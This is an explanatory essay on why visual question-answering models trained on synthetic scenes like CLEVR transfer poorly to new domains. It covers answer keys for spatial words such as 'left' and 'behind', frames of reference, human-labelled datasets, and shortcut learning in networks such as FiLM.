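# Why neural visual-reasoning models trained on synthetic scenes often fail to carry their understanding into new domains

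## What are these models, and what is the argument against them?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image or video. Given a photograph of a kitchen and the question "Is the kettle left of the stove?", a VQA system should answer "yes" or "no". In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task, in which people may ask anything about a picture, and released about 250,000 images with 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. They had practical uses in mind, such as helping people with impaired sight. They also thought the task was a good test, because answering arbitrary questions takes a more detailed understanding of a picture than writing a generic caption, and because many of the answers are short enough for a computer to grade.

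Another kind of VQA dataset soon followed, in which a program arranges and renders every scene. Within three years, neural networks had near-perfect scores on these synthetic scenes. Critics replied that the skill was specific to the dataset and that none of the understanding would transfer to another domain, meaning another family of images and questions from a different source. Their argument combines several claims that are not all supported by the same evidence.

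### From three-part networks to vision-language models

The classic VQA model has an image encoder, a question encoder and a part that combines their outputs. Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016) tested several models of this design in *CLEVR*. Their image encoder was a convolutional network already trained to classify photographs. Each picture was shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and the network turned it into either one list of 2,048 numbers for the whole picture or a 14-by-14 grid with 1,024 numbers in each cell. In most of the models, the question encoder was a recurrent network, which processes the words one at a time and whose final state represents the whole question. The simplest combiner joins the lists of numbers from the two encoders end to end and feeds them to a small network, which gives every possible answer a probability. A more elaborate combiner uses attention, which weights the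 cells of the grid according to the question so that the region around the relevant object counts for more.

Training needs only triples of image, question and correct answer. The model outputs its probabilities for the possible answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answer slightly more probable next time. The procedure does not reward the model for reaching the answer in the way the question's author intended, so the model can learn any regularity that produces right answers. Such a regularity is called a shortcut. For example, Johnson and colleagues note that people tend to ask "What covers the ground?" about pictures with snow in them, so a model can answer "snow" without using the picture. They compare such models to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching it.

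One limit on transfer is built into any model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, because it can never give an answer outside the list. CLEVR, the dataset that Johnson and colleagues built, has 28 possible answers: yes and no, the numbers from zero to ten, eight colors, three shapes, two sizes and two materials. A network with only those 28 outputs cannot answer "a kettle", however well it has learned to interpret images.

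Vision-language models (VLMs) do not have that limit. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the early VQA models as bespoke, each engineered for its task and trained on a relatively small dataset. A VLM instead learns from millions or billions of image-text pairs from the web, and its developers then adapt it to many tasks. Like the earlier models, it has a visual encoder, a language model and a component that connects them, but the language model now does most of the processing. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill et al., 2026) explains how these parts work together. The encoder turns each patch of the image into a vector. A small network called a projector maps each vector into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then takes in the mapped patches, followed by the question, as if they were all words, and writes its answer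 piece by piece.

Lee and colleagues trained only the projector, but they note that most current VLMs are trained by updating the encoder and the language model together. Some recent ones have no separate encoder. In Gemma 4 12B, which Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) examined in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, patches of pixels pass through a light embedding layer straight into the language model.

The scale of training is very different too. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the training of one family of VLMs in unusual detail. Pretraining used roughly 2.2 trillion tokens (small pieces of text or image), of which the first 67 billion trained only the connecting part. The data included VQA examples and relational phrases such as "the cup to the left of the laptop". The Qwen team took these spatial examples from both real scenes and synthetic layouts, and generated the questions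 with templates and language models. So a modern VLM has probably seen something like a synthetic spatial question long before anyone tests it on one. This often makes it harder to say what counts as out-of-domain for a VLM than for a network trained on a single dataset.

### CLEVR

CLEVR stands for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning. Its scenes contain three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, in shiny metal or matte rubber, and in one of eight colors, which makes 96 possible kinds of object. A program picks the objects and their positions at random, but keeps them from intersecting and leaves each at least partly visible. The graphics software Blender then renders the scene, with the lights and camera shifted slightly at random. The full dataset has 100,000 images and just under a million questions. The training set has 70,000 images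 and 699,989 questions, and the rest are divided evenly between the validation and test sets.

The program that builds each scene can also record exactly what is in it. This record, called a scene graph, lists the objects, their properties and the relations between them. Each question is also written as a functional program, a chain of simple operations that a computer can run on the scene graph to get the answer.

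Johnson and colleagues work through a small case. The scene has a small brown cube at the front, a gray cylinder behind it, and a large brown cube behind both. The question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", and its program runs from the inside out:

| Step | Operation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `scene` | small cube, cylinder, large cube |
| 2 | `filter_shape`, set to cylinder | a set containing only the cylinder |
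| 3 | `unique` | the cylinder, as a single object |
| 4 | `relate`, set to behind | a set containing only the large cube |
| 5 | `filter_shape`, set to cube | the same set, since nothing drops out |
| 6 | `unique` | the large cube, as a single object |
| 7 | `query_color` | brown |

The `unique` operation also checks that the question is well-posed. If the scene had contained two cylinders, step 3 would have failed and the generator would have discarded the question.

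The example also shows that a network can answer correctly without using the whole question. Both cubes are brown, so the much shorter question "What color is the cube?" has the same answer, and a network that ignored the cylinder and the word "behind" would still be right. Johnson and colleagues call the shortest program that yields the same answer the "effective question". They could compute it for every question in the dataset because they had the scene graphs, which ordinary photographs don't come with.

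To produce questions in bulk, they wrote 90 question families. Each family is a program with blanks in it and about four English wordings. The generator fills in the blanks, runs the program on the scene graph to get the answer, and prints one of the wordings. It also discards questions until the answers within a family are roughly even, so that the answer is hard to guess from the wording. This worked well for colors, where a network that received the question but no image got about one in eight right, which is chance. It worked less well for counting, where the same network answered 42 percent of questions correctly, even though they had eleven possible answers.

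Researchers used synthetic scenes because they allow this degree of control. When a model fails on a photograph, the cause might be poor recognition, poor reasoning or missing knowledge of the world, and researchers can't tell which from the score. In synthetic scenes, the simple shapes are easy to recognize, and everything relevant is in the picture, so common sense about kitchens or dogs doesn't help. Each question's program lists the operations the question requires, so researchers can compare a model's accuracy on counting with its accuracy on, say, comparing two colors.

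Johnson and colleagues stressed that "accuracy on CLEVR is not an end goal in itself". They wrote that a system hand-built around the rules of the CLEVR world might do well there without generalizing to real settings. They wanted people to use the dataset alongside others, as a diagnostic. But later work treated the CLEVR score as an achievement, and the critics were mostly responding to that work.

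### The argument from Rochester

The critics were computer scientists at the University of Rochester who were building a program that answers spoken questions about real blocks on a real table. In *A Spoken Dialogue System for Spatial Question Answering in a Physical Blocks World* (2019), Platonov, Kane and colleagues discussed a system with near-perfect scores on CLEVR. They objected that CLEVR's images and questions were synthetic and that its answer key relied on "greatly simplified models of the available relations". Human judgments are far more subtle, they wrote, and it would be hard to build a realistic training set large enough for a neural network. Six months later, in *History-Aware Question Answering in a Blocks World Dialogue System* (2020), Kane, Platonov and Schubert stated the argument most fully, making five logically independent claims in one paragraph of their survey of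 related work.

Critics begin with the limited variety of the scenes, which is hard to dispute. CLEVR has 96 kinds of object, and its training set of 70,000 images shows each of them thousands of times. *GQA* (2019), which introduced a dataset of compositional questions about real photographs, similarly argues that having so few object classes and properties makes CLEVR vulnerable to models that memorize all the combinations. But how much this narrowness harms transfer has to be tested empirically and can't be determined by counting the objects.

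The complaint about simplified ground truth concerns the answers that a dataset counts as correct. In CLEVR, "left" covers any distance to the left, regardless of depth or any objects in between. If people use the word more narrowly, a network that learned CLEVR perfectly would still give answers that people reject. More varied pictures or a better network would not fix this, because the answer key would be wrong. Johnson and colleagues knew that they were simplifying. They had found it difficult to generate spatial questions that matched ordinary usage, and had settled for an unambiguous rule.

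Kane and colleagues also object to "domain-specific procedural formalisms", meaning functional programs like the one in the table above. CLEVR's operations filter, count and compare objects by four attributes and relate them in four directions. No operation checks whether one block touches another or which block somebody moved last, and visitors to the Rochester table asked about both. This objection seems right, but it applies only to systems that use the programs. Neuro-symbolic systems often do, with a network translating the question into a program and explicit rules executing it. The networks that Johnson and colleagues tested learned from the English questions and the answers alone. The general scheme has also proved fairly portable. *GQA* applies it to photographs by generating questions from a scene graph of each picture, and *Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies it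 to scenes of cars, buses and bicycles. The vocabulary of operations remains tied to the domain, and somebody has to extend it whenever people want to ask about something new.

Kane and colleagues grant that the architectures, meaning the networks' designs before any training, "could probably be carried over to other domains". But they argue that the results of training would not transfer, with "no carry-over of conceptual understanding or language understanding". They conclude that each new domain would need large new training sets, both for its objects and spatial relations and for its language, and that the demand for data would keep growing as the scenes became more complex.

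They offer these last two claims, about carry-over and data, as a judgment. They did not train a network in one domain and test it in another, and in this passage they cite nobody who did. Their evaluation, with four student volunteers, tested their own dialogue system. When Platonov and colleagues published a shorter version of the 2019 paper in July 2020, they kept only the complaints about unrealistic spatial models and domain-specific formalisms. The shorter version had just four pages, so leaving out the other two claims is weak evidence that they had changed their minds. Even so, the most far-reaching part of the argument appears only in a couple of clauses in one paper.

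The claim of "no carry-over" is more useful if it means that too little carries over to remove the need for a new training set. Taken strictly, it would be false as soon as a model trained on blocks did slightly better somewhere else than an untrained one. Researchers can test the looser claim by running the trained model unchanged on the new domain and scoring its answers. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from the new domain, and count how many examples it needs compared with a network trained from scratch. The two tests can disagree. A model might fail badly at first and then catch up after a few hundred examples. Something useful would then have carried over, which would weaken the claim that the model needs a new training set more than the claim that its understanding doesn't transfer.

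The argument also dates from before VLMs became the usual approach to VQA. In 2020 it was natural to assume that each domain would need its own training set. With pretraining, developers train a model once on an enormous and very mixed collection of data, and hope that a new domain will require little or nothing extra. The Rochester group may have been wrong about neural networks, or they may have been right that these models need a lot of data, which the industry then supplied.

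### Four ways for a question to be new

"New domain" is too broad a term for testing any of this, because a test can differ from the training data in distinct ways.

A test can contain new combinations of familiar parts. Johnson and colleagues built such a test by restricting the colors of shapes in CLEVR. In one version, cubes are only gray, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are only the other four colors, including red. In the other version, the two shapes swap palettes. A network trained on the first version has seen cubes and red objects, but never a red cube. Handling such new combinations correctly is called compositional generalization.

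The images can change from plain cubes to buses with textured panels, or from renderings to photographs. If the questions and correct answers are still of the same kind, the difficulty is in recognizing what is in the picture.

The questions can also be new while the pictures stay the same. Sometimes only the phrasing changes. Li and colleagues point out that people often include unnecessary details, as in "what color is the large bus behind the cyan car" when the scene has just one bus, and these details can cause a model to make mistakes. Other questions require an operation that was never part of the training, such as remembering where a block stood a minute ago. These demands are very different, so a study that reports a drop in performance on "new questions" should make clear which it tested.

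Last, a spatial word can have a new meaning. In their own system, Platonov and colleagues distinguish two senses of "in front of". In one, block A is in front of block B if A is nearer to the observer and, from the observer's position, overlaps B or comes close to it. In the other, A is in front of B if it lies within a cone that spreads from B toward the front of the table, wherever the observer is. When the observer stands at the side of the table, the two senses can give opposite answers to the same question about the same picture. A model that sees and reasons perfectly can still answer wrongly, because it can't tell from the image or the question which sense the answer key uses.

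Most real changes of domain mix these together, so Li and colleagues built Super-CLEVR to vary one factor at a time: how complex the objects look, how much redundant detail the questions carry, how often each object and attribute appears, and which shapes go with which colors. None of these four factors changes what a spatial word means. Moving from CLEVR to household photographs can change the combinations, the images, the questions and the meanings all at once. If a model's score then falls by thirty points, we can't tell from the drop alone how much each change contributed.

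## How do answer keys define "left" and "behind", and how do people use the words?

CLEVR has four spatial relations: left, right, behind and in front. The ordinary meanings of these words depend on viewpoint and context as well as on where the objects are, but Johnson and colleagues settled for a short, unambiguous rule.

### CLEVR's rule

The rule needs only the direction of the camera and the positions of the objects on the floor. The camera points down at the scene at an angle. Removing the downward part of its direction leaves an arrow that lies flat on the ground and points away from the viewer. This arrow is the "behind" vector. If v is the camera's direction and n is a vector of length one that points straight up, the behind vector d is

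d = v − (v · n) n

The dot stands for the dot product, which measures how far one vector extends in the direction of another. Now take two objects P and Q, at ground positions p and q. P is behind Q if

d · (p − q) > 0

which means that P is further along the arrow than Q. If the result is negative, P is in front of Q. Turning the arrow a quarter turn to the left gives a second vector, and the same test with that vector separates left from right.

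Suppose the viewer looks along the positive y-axis, with x increasing to the right. A sphere stands at (0, 0), cube A at (−0.5, 4) and cube B at (−2, 0.5). The behind vector is then (0, 1) and the left vector is (−1, 0), so the two tests simply give each cube's distance behind the sphere and its distance to the left:

| Cube | Distance to the left | Distance behind | Angle from straight left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
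| A | 0.5 | 4 | about 83 degrees |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | about 14 degrees |

Any positive distance is enough, so in the answer key both cubes are left of the sphere and both are behind it. But A is almost directly behind the sphere and B is almost directly beside it, so most people would probably call A "behind" and B "left". Asked how many cubes are left of the sphere, they would probably answer one, while the key has two. The question "What color is the cube left of the sphere?" would never enter the dataset for this scene, because it requires exactly one such cube and the generator would find two, though a person would probably answer with the color of B.

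Cases like cube A aren't rare. The rule counts everything in the left half of the floor as "left", including objects more than 45 degrees from straight left, which are further in front of the sphere or behind it than to its side. If objects lay evenly in all directions around the sphere, half of those counted as "left" would be in this group.

The generator avoids placing one object only slightly to the left of another or only slightly behind it. According to the documentation of the released code, *CLEVR Image Generation*, it keeps every pair of objects a minimum distance apart along the ground, both from left to right and from front to back. The CLEVR paper instead describes these distances as gaps between the objects' centers in the picture. If the generator can't find a suitable place for an object after a set number of attempts, it deletes all the objects and starts the scene again.

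Because of this margin, no question depends on whether a cube is very slightly to the left or to the right. The margin does little to help with cube A, where the problem is that the dividing line is in the wrong place for ordinary English. The margin also makes every pair of objects in CLEVR at least slightly diagonal. A cube exactly level with the sphere and two units to its left would be about the clearest example of "left", but the generator would reject that placement because the front-to-back distance is zero.

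### Spatial words as matters of degree

The Rochester group had built an alternative before they criticized CLEVR. *Computational Models for Spatial Prepositions* (Platonov and Schubert, 2018) describes a program that scores each relation from 0 to 1 to estimate whether people would accept it. The program works on 3D models of colored blocks on a flat surface and of rooms full of furniture and household objects.

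To score how "near" two objects are, the program first divides the distance between their centers by the sum of their radii, so that half a meter is far apart for two cups and close for two sofas. It then adjusts the score based on the rest of the scene. Platonov and Schubert give the example of two objects with an ambiguous raw score of 0.55. If nothing else in the scene is as near to the first object, the program raises the score a little. So whether people would call a cup "near" a lamp can depend on where other objects are. CLEVR's rule can't reproduce this, because it uses only the positions of the two objects being compared.

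For "on", the program applies several rules and keeps the highest score. One rule averages the scores for "above" and "touching", which covers a book on a table. Another requires only contact if the second object is larger and flat and the first is well off the ground, which covers a picture on a wall. A third handles piles by lowering the score slightly at each step, so the top book of a short stack still counts as being on the table. This rule doesn't continue past a conspicuous object, so a book on a table doesn't count as being on the floor beneath it.

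Relations such as "above" use a cone spreading from the reference object, like the cone in one of the Rochester system's two senses of "in front of". A cone would also handle the two cubes well, because if "left" covered 45 degrees on either side of straight left, B would be inside and A outside. For left and right, however, Platonov and Schubert projected both objects onto the plane that the observer sees and compared the flattened shapes. This discards depth, much as CLEVR does. It somewhat weakens the group's later complaint that "left" in CLEVR holds "regardless of depth", although their version still produces a graded score.

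To check the program's scores, Platonov and Schubert asked people whether a relation held in a picture, with five possible responses from "yes" to "no". The program's judgments didn't differ from people's much more than people's judgments differed from one another. For most relations, the program also found the object being described more than 90 percent of the time. Platonov and Schubert considered this the more important test. People mostly use spatial words to point something out, and a listener can often find "the box to the left of the table" without deciding exactly where "left" ends.

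The programmers had set the numbers in these rules by hand. *Modeling Semantics and Pragmatics of Spatial Prepositions via Hierarchical Common-Sense Primitives* (Platonov, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version that learned them from fewer than 7,000 human annotations. Small neural networks trained on the same annotations for comparison also performed quite well. The networks received each object's position, bounding box and front as numbers, so they didn't have to interpret a picture. Still, the result suggests that a neural network can learn something close to human usage if it is trained on human answers.

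When the team asked annotators to judge every relation between two objects, many of the judgments felt forced, and annotators tended to overthink them. This difficulty matters for any yes-or-no answer key. People asked to describe a scene freely choose the stronger or more informative word. They say that a cup is on a table, not that it is touching the table or near it, though all three are true. So the team had annotators pick the best description first and then list the other acceptable ones.

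The same distinction applies to cube A. Someone might agree, if pressed, that it is slightly to the left of the sphere, yet never describe it that way. In that case, CLEVR's key would give a correct spatial relation, but not one people would use to describe the cube. The mismatch would matter little in a question like "Is cube A left of the sphere?", but more in a phrase like "the cube left of the sphere", which has to pick out one object.

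In *Encoding Spatial Relations from Natural Language*, Ramalho, Kočiský and colleagues (2018) generated rooms containing two or three colored objects. A program described each room using the scene graph and the camera's position, so the descriptions were correct by construction. When annotators compared them with the matching pictures, they judged only 66.39 percent to be a perfect match, or 91.70 percent with partial matches included. Ramalho and colleagues suggest that part of the shortfall arose because some annotators penalized missing details, such as the background color, or disagreed about color names. But they also describe a case very like cube A, in which one object is behind another and shifted slightly to the left. Some annotators preferred "behind and left", others just "behind" or, in some circumstances, just "to the left of", and they considered the alternatives invalid.

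### Left from whose point of view?

The meaning of "left" depends on a frame of reference, the viewpoint from which somebody judges the word. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a potted plant and a bench. The plant is left of the bench from the viewer's position, but right of it from the bench's own position, as for someone sitting on it. Linguists call the first frame relative and the second intrinsic. A third frame, the absolute one, uses fixed directions such as north, but English speakers rarely use it for objects a few feet apart.

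CLEVR uses only the viewer's frame. This choice hardly matters for its cubes, spheres and cylinders, which have no front, but it matters in scenes with benches, cars or people. Liu and colleagues examined 616 true statements about left and right in their dataset of photographs and found that 84 percent were true only in the viewer's frame, 11 percent only in the object's own frame, and 5 percent in both. Someone who always judged from the viewer's position would accept 89 percent of them. CLEVR's choice of frame therefore approximates ordinary English fairly well, and better than its choice of boundary does.

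The approximation is worse for some subjects and some speakers. Of the statements that mentioned a person, 16 percent were true only in the intrinsic frame, compared with 9 percent of other statements. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which children described drawings of a person and a tree. Children who spoke Standard Australian English preferred the viewer's frame for "in front of" and "behind", while those who spoke Aboriginal English preferred the intrinsic frame.

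Dataset builders have handled this differently. Liu and colleagues told annotators to accept a statement about left, right, front or behind if it was true in either frame. The plant is then correctly "at the right side of the bench", although it is on the left of the picture. A model that had learned CLEVR's rule would mark this caption false. *Rel3D* (Goyal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) distinguished the two frames. Crowd workers were asked to arrange two objects so that, for instance, a person was to the left of a car, with no mention of frames. Each worker then saw the scene from another viewpoint and said whether the relation still held. A worker who answered yes had used the car's own frame.

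The workers' choices depended on both the object and the word. When workers favored the intrinsic frame for "left" with an object, they usually favored it for "right" too, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation between "in front of" and "behind" was only 0.4, and for some objects, such as cameras, workers treated the two very differently. Assigning one frame to each word or one to each object won't reproduce these choices.

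A synthetic dataset can still teach the intrinsic frame. Ahrens, Kerzel and colleagues (2022) note in *Knowing Earlier what Right Means to You* that the vast majority of diagnostic datasets use the viewer's frame. They adapted CLEVR's question generator to scenes of gray prisms, each with a colored arrow on top to mark its front, and asked questions from the perspective of a particular prism. Two networks from the CLEVR literature learned first to find the objects, then to judge which way each one pointed, and only then to answer questions about relations. Accuracy on direction leveled off at about 85 percent, which Ahrens and colleagues attribute to prisms near the border between two compass directions, where the exact answer key again drew a sharp line.

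Photographs make the task harder because no arrows show which way objects face. Liu and colleagues trained ViLT, a pretrained vision-language model of the time, to identify the frame of reference used in a true statement about left or right. It did poorly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of about 57 out of 100. The training still helped when they next trained the model to judge left-right statements as true or false. Its accuracy was 59.2 percent, compared with 54.2 percent without the earlier training.

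Researchers now commonly treat the frame of reference as a basic property of a spatial task. *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) classifies tasks by their frame of reference, by whether they need exact quantities or only categories such as "left", and by whether the scene stays fixed or the solver has to imagine it changing. CLEVR's spatial questions cover only a small part of this range, because they use categories, their scenes are static, and none of them depends on which way an object faces.

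### Datasets with human answers

Three datasets use answers collected from people on a fairly large scale, instead of answers computed by a rule. In all three, the task is to decide whether a stated relation holds in a picture, so guessing is right about 50 percent of the time.

For Visual Spatial Reasoning, annotators saw two photographs that each contained the same two kinds of object, such as a cat and a laptop. They had to choose a relation that was true in one photograph and false in the other, which discouraged trivial relations such as "near". At least three other people then checked each item. The final dataset has 10,972 items and 66 relations, including "facing", "parallel to" and "surrounding", which CLEVR lacks.

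*SpatialSense* (Yang, Russakovsky and Deng, 2019) collected hard cases by having annotators play against a simple program that guessed whether a relation was true from the objects' names and their positions in the picture. The annotators had to find relations that the program would get wrong. Their items include a dog that isn't in the water because it is on a pier, and a ball that is in front of a child although it appears off to the right. The dataset has 17,498 items on 11,569 images and covers nine relations.

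Rel3D is the most useful of the three for separating the critics' complaints because it pairs synthetic scenes with human answers. Workers first arranged two objects to make a relation true, then moved or turned one of them just far enough to make it false. The two scenes in each pair are otherwise identical, so the background, lighting and object names don't reveal which scene satisfies the relation. The dataset contains 9,990 scenes covering 30 relations, and 27,336 images rendered from those scenes.

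| Dataset | Pictures | People | Best image model in the original study | Object positions in the picture only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual Spatial Reasoning | photographs | 95.4% | 70.1% | not tested |
| SpatialSense | photographs | 94.6% | 71.3% | 68.8% |
| Rel3D | rendered scenes | 94.25% | 73.3% | 74.1% |

People score close to 95 percent on all three datasets, but this apparent agreement about spatial words comes partly from how the datasets were built. Liu and colleagues dropped an item if fewer than two-thirds of the checkers agreed with the original label. Before that step, the checkers agreed unanimously with the label on only 69.1 percent of items. Of 100 disputed items the team examined, about 30 contained annotation errors and the rest were ambiguous. Disputes were common for "near", "close to", "in front of" and "at the side of", and rare for "inside" and "part of".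 Goyal and colleagues also kept only images for which other workers confirmed the label. People were therefore scored on the clearer cases, and the datasets mostly lack the ambiguous cases that a graded model could represent.

The models in the table date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do, but the pattern of their errors is more informative. In Visual Spatial Reasoning, a model's accuracy on a relation had no apparent connection with how often the relation occurred in the data. Accuracy stayed close to chance on relations that depended on which way something faced, and Liu and colleagues concluded that these were inherently hard for the models, regardless of the number of examples. This complicates the critics' claim about data, because more examples of the same kind might not have helped much with "facing away from".

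"Near" was difficult in another way. Liu and colleagues made a second version of the test in which none of the kinds of object had appeared in training. Accuracy on the group of relations that includes "near" and "far from" fell from almost 75 percent to chance, probably because the distance that counts as near depends on the objects. A person near an oven is much closer to it than a person near a train. The models had learned roughly what counts as near for the objects in the training data, and this did not carry over to other objects. In CLEVR, new objects can't change the meaning of a relation in this way because its relations don't depend on distance.

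Yang and colleagues found something similar for position when they trained a small model to choose among nine spatial words using only the rectangles around two objects. After training on Visual Genome, a large collection of annotated photographs, the model chose the right word 65.3 percent of the time on that collection and 33.8 percent of the time on SpatialSense. People chose the words in both datasets. In Visual Genome, an object "to the left of" another was nearly always further left in the picture. SpatialSense's annotators often judged from an object's own frame, so a person "to the left of" a car could appear on the right in the image. They were trying to defeat a program that relied on position in the image, so SpatialSense must contain more of these cases than ordinary speech does. The result therefore exaggerates the difference, but it shows that a model can fail to transfer between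 two sets of human answers, as well as between a rule and human answers.

Rel3D gives the best indication of how well geometry alone can predict people's answers. Goyal and colleagues gave a small network the true 3D position, size and orientation of both objects, including which side was the front, and trained it on the human answers. It reached 85 percent, compared with 74 percent for a model that used only the rectangles around the objects in the picture. The comparison isn't fair, as they acknowledge, because the first network received information that the other had to infer. Still, it suggests that much of what people mean by these words depends on 3D layout and orientation. The remaining gap to human performance is partly due to shape. The network treated every object as a box, so it didn't classify a ball beneath a television's raised screen as under the television.

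Their data also partly support CLEVR's rule. When workers judged "left" from the observer's position, a fairly clean boundary separated the scenes where the relation held from those where it failed. The intrinsic frame had no such boundary, because the reference object could face in any direction. So a simple rule based on the viewer's position is the right kind of rule for one common sense of "left", even if CLEVR puts the boundary too far out.

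A program can label real photographs, so a dataset of photographs may not contain human answers. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work that extracted six spatial relations from the rectangles around objects in photographs, and they object that most relations are too complex to identify this way. Such labels would share much of the weakness of CLEVR's answer key. A dataset can also combine synthetic pictures with human answers.

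### What a model learns by mastering the rule

The main argument for CLEVR's rule is that it makes errors easy to diagnose, because any wrong answer to a CLEVR question is the model's error. When people supply the answers, the label itself may be wrong. Two people who labeled Visual Spatial Reasoning from scratch disagreed with its answers on about one item in twenty. For comparing two networks on a chain of three spatial steps, a consistent rule is therefore better, even if it is crude, than a realistic one that is sometimes wrong.

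The rule also takes little effort to apply. It supplied the answers to all of CLEVR's nearly 700,000 training questions, while the larger training set of Visual Spatial Reasoning has 7,680 items. Platonov, Kane and colleagues (2019) avoided needing a large training set by writing the spatial relations by hand, which takes even less data but requires somebody to work out each word.

Despite these two advantages, the rule isn't a good account of English. A model that has mastered it can order the objects in a scene from left to right and from front to back, which requires finding the objects and working out where they are relative to the viewer. But the model can apply the rule without determining how far apart two objects are, whether something stands between them, which way they face, or whether "behind" would be a more natural word than "left".

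The model may not need to represent depth. On a flat floor seen from above, objects that are further back usually appear higher in the picture, so a network could come close to CLEVR's "behind" by comparing heights in the image. But that network would wrongly judge a ceiling lamp to be behind the table underneath it. A network that had worked out where each object stood on the floor could learn a narrower "left" from new examples much more easily, because it would already have the distances and angles it needed. CLEVR's test questions do little to distinguish the two networks, since both could answer nearly all of them correctly.

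## Do models trained on synthetic scenes learn relations or shortcuts?

A network might score well on CLEVR without having learned even the dataset's simplified versions of "left" and "behind". Researchers can check this by keeping the images as simple as the training images and changing only the questions or the combinations of properties, so unfamiliar textures and lighting can't explain a failure. Such tests showed that the first CLEVR models relied heavily on shortcuts. Later models with near-perfect CLEVR scores handled relations much better, but most still made many mistakes when familiar phrases appeared in new arrangements.

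### Three tests in the CLEVR paper

A network can take a shortcut on a spatial question by using an object's position in the picture and ignoring the object it is supposed to be compared with. If a question asks what the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere is made of, and the front half of the picture contains only one purple cube, the network can find the cube without looking for the sphere. Johnson and colleagues identified such questions by changing the `relate` operation in the programs so that it ignored the reference object and returned everything in the matching half of the image. If the answer stayed the same, absolute position was enough to answer the question, and they left the question out of the test.

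Johnson and colleagues' best network, which used attention, was significantly less accurate at naming an object's properties on the remaining questions. On counting questions, no network beat the one that received no image. On questions about whether an object exists, none beat a baseline that always gave the most common answer for that type of question. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the networks had not learned what the spatial words meant. These questions may also have been harder for other reasons, such as having more candidate objects, but that would not easily explain why the image did not help with counting.

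Another test used the effective question, the shortest program that gives the same answer as the full one. On questions about an object's properties, every network's accuracy fell as the effective question got longer, but accuracy had no apparent connection with the length of the full program. If the networks had worked through every step, longer full programs should have been harder. So the networks answered long questions correctly mainly when they could ignore part of them, as in the earlier example with two brown cubes.

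The last test swapped the color palettes of cubes and cylinders after training. When asked for the color of a cube or cylinder, the best network was right 85 percent of the time with the old palettes and 51 percent with the new ones. Spheres came in all eight colors throughout, and accuracy on them stayed about the same, so the network could still recognize every color. Accuracy on questions about material fell much less, from 90 to 81 percent for the best network and not at all for the others.

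If a network had rigidly learned which colors each shape can have, it would have scored zero on the swapped shapes, because every correct answer broke that rule. So the best network's knowledge of color carried over to the new combinations about half the time. The training data had also strongly biased it, and this bias often outweighed what was in the picture.

### How later networks reached near-perfect scores

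The best network in the CLEVR paper, an attention network, answered 68.5 percent of all questions correctly but did no better than guessing when it had to compare a property of two objects. Within a year, the relation network in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, 2017) reached 95.5 percent, above the 92.6 percent that people scored. It divides the picture into a grid of cells and applies the same small network to every pair of cells, together with the question. It then adds up the results, and another small network turns the sum into an answer. Comparison is therefore built into the design, and training only has to determine what to compare. Better training explains some of the gain, since the older attention network reached 76.6 percent when Santoro and colleagues tuned it.

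Other designs did even better. A neural module network translates the question into a program, then joins small trained networks, one for each operation. This approach reached 96.9 percent, though it learned from the programs as well as the answers. MAC, designed by Drew Hudson and Christopher Manning, goes over the image several times, each time with a new instruction derived from the question, and keeps its interim results in a memory. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) reached 97.7 percent with a network that had no special parts for comparing objects or following programs.

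FiLM stands for feature-wise linear modulation. A convolutional network first turns the picture into 128 feature maps. Each map is a 14-by-14 grid of numbers that show how strongly some visual pattern is present in each part of the picture. A recurrent network processes the question and produces two numbers for every map, γ and β. The FiLM layer then replaces each value F in the map with

γF + β

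and the next step sets any negative result to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that one map responds to red, with a value of 3 at a red cube and 1 at a brown cylinder. If the question is about red things, the network might choose γ = 1 and β = −2. The cube then keeps a value of 1, while the cylinder's value becomes −1 and is set to zero. If color is irrelevant to the question, γ = 0 and β = 0 switch the whole map off.

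The model repeats this in four blocks, each with its own γ and β values. Between these adjustments, ordinary convolutions combine the maps and mix information from neighboring cells. The model then takes the highest value in each map, and a small classifier turns those values into a probability for each of the 28 answers.

Perez and colleagues found signs that their network had learned to treat parts of a question separately, although it was trained without the programs. In a version with six blocks, the γ and β values in the first block were similar for questions about the same property, such as naming a color and comparing two colors. In the last block, they were similar for questions that used the same kind of operation, such as comparison.

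But FiLM also failed the color swap. When Perez and colleagues trained it on one set of palettes, it answered 98.3 percent of all questions correctly with those palettes and 75.6 percent with the other set. The older attention network scored lower on both sets but dropped less, from 80.3 to 68.7 percent. In *Transfer Learning in Visual and Relational Reasoning* (2019), Jayram, Marois and colleagues found that all the models they compared scored around 75 percent after the swap. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, concludes that later remedies such as more varied training data reduced these failures but did not eliminate them.

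One FiLM experiment suggests that some of the errors came from how the network turned unfamiliar phrases into the γ and β values that control its image processing. For questions about cyan cubes, which the network had never seen, Perez and colleagues replaced the values it produced with its values for cyan spheres, plus those for brown cubes, minus those for brown spheres. This kind of substitution was possible for a third of the questions in the swapped test, and accuracy on these rose from 71.5 to 80.7 percent. The part of the network that processed images could evidently separate color from shape better than the network's normal answers showed.

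### Familiar phrases in new questions

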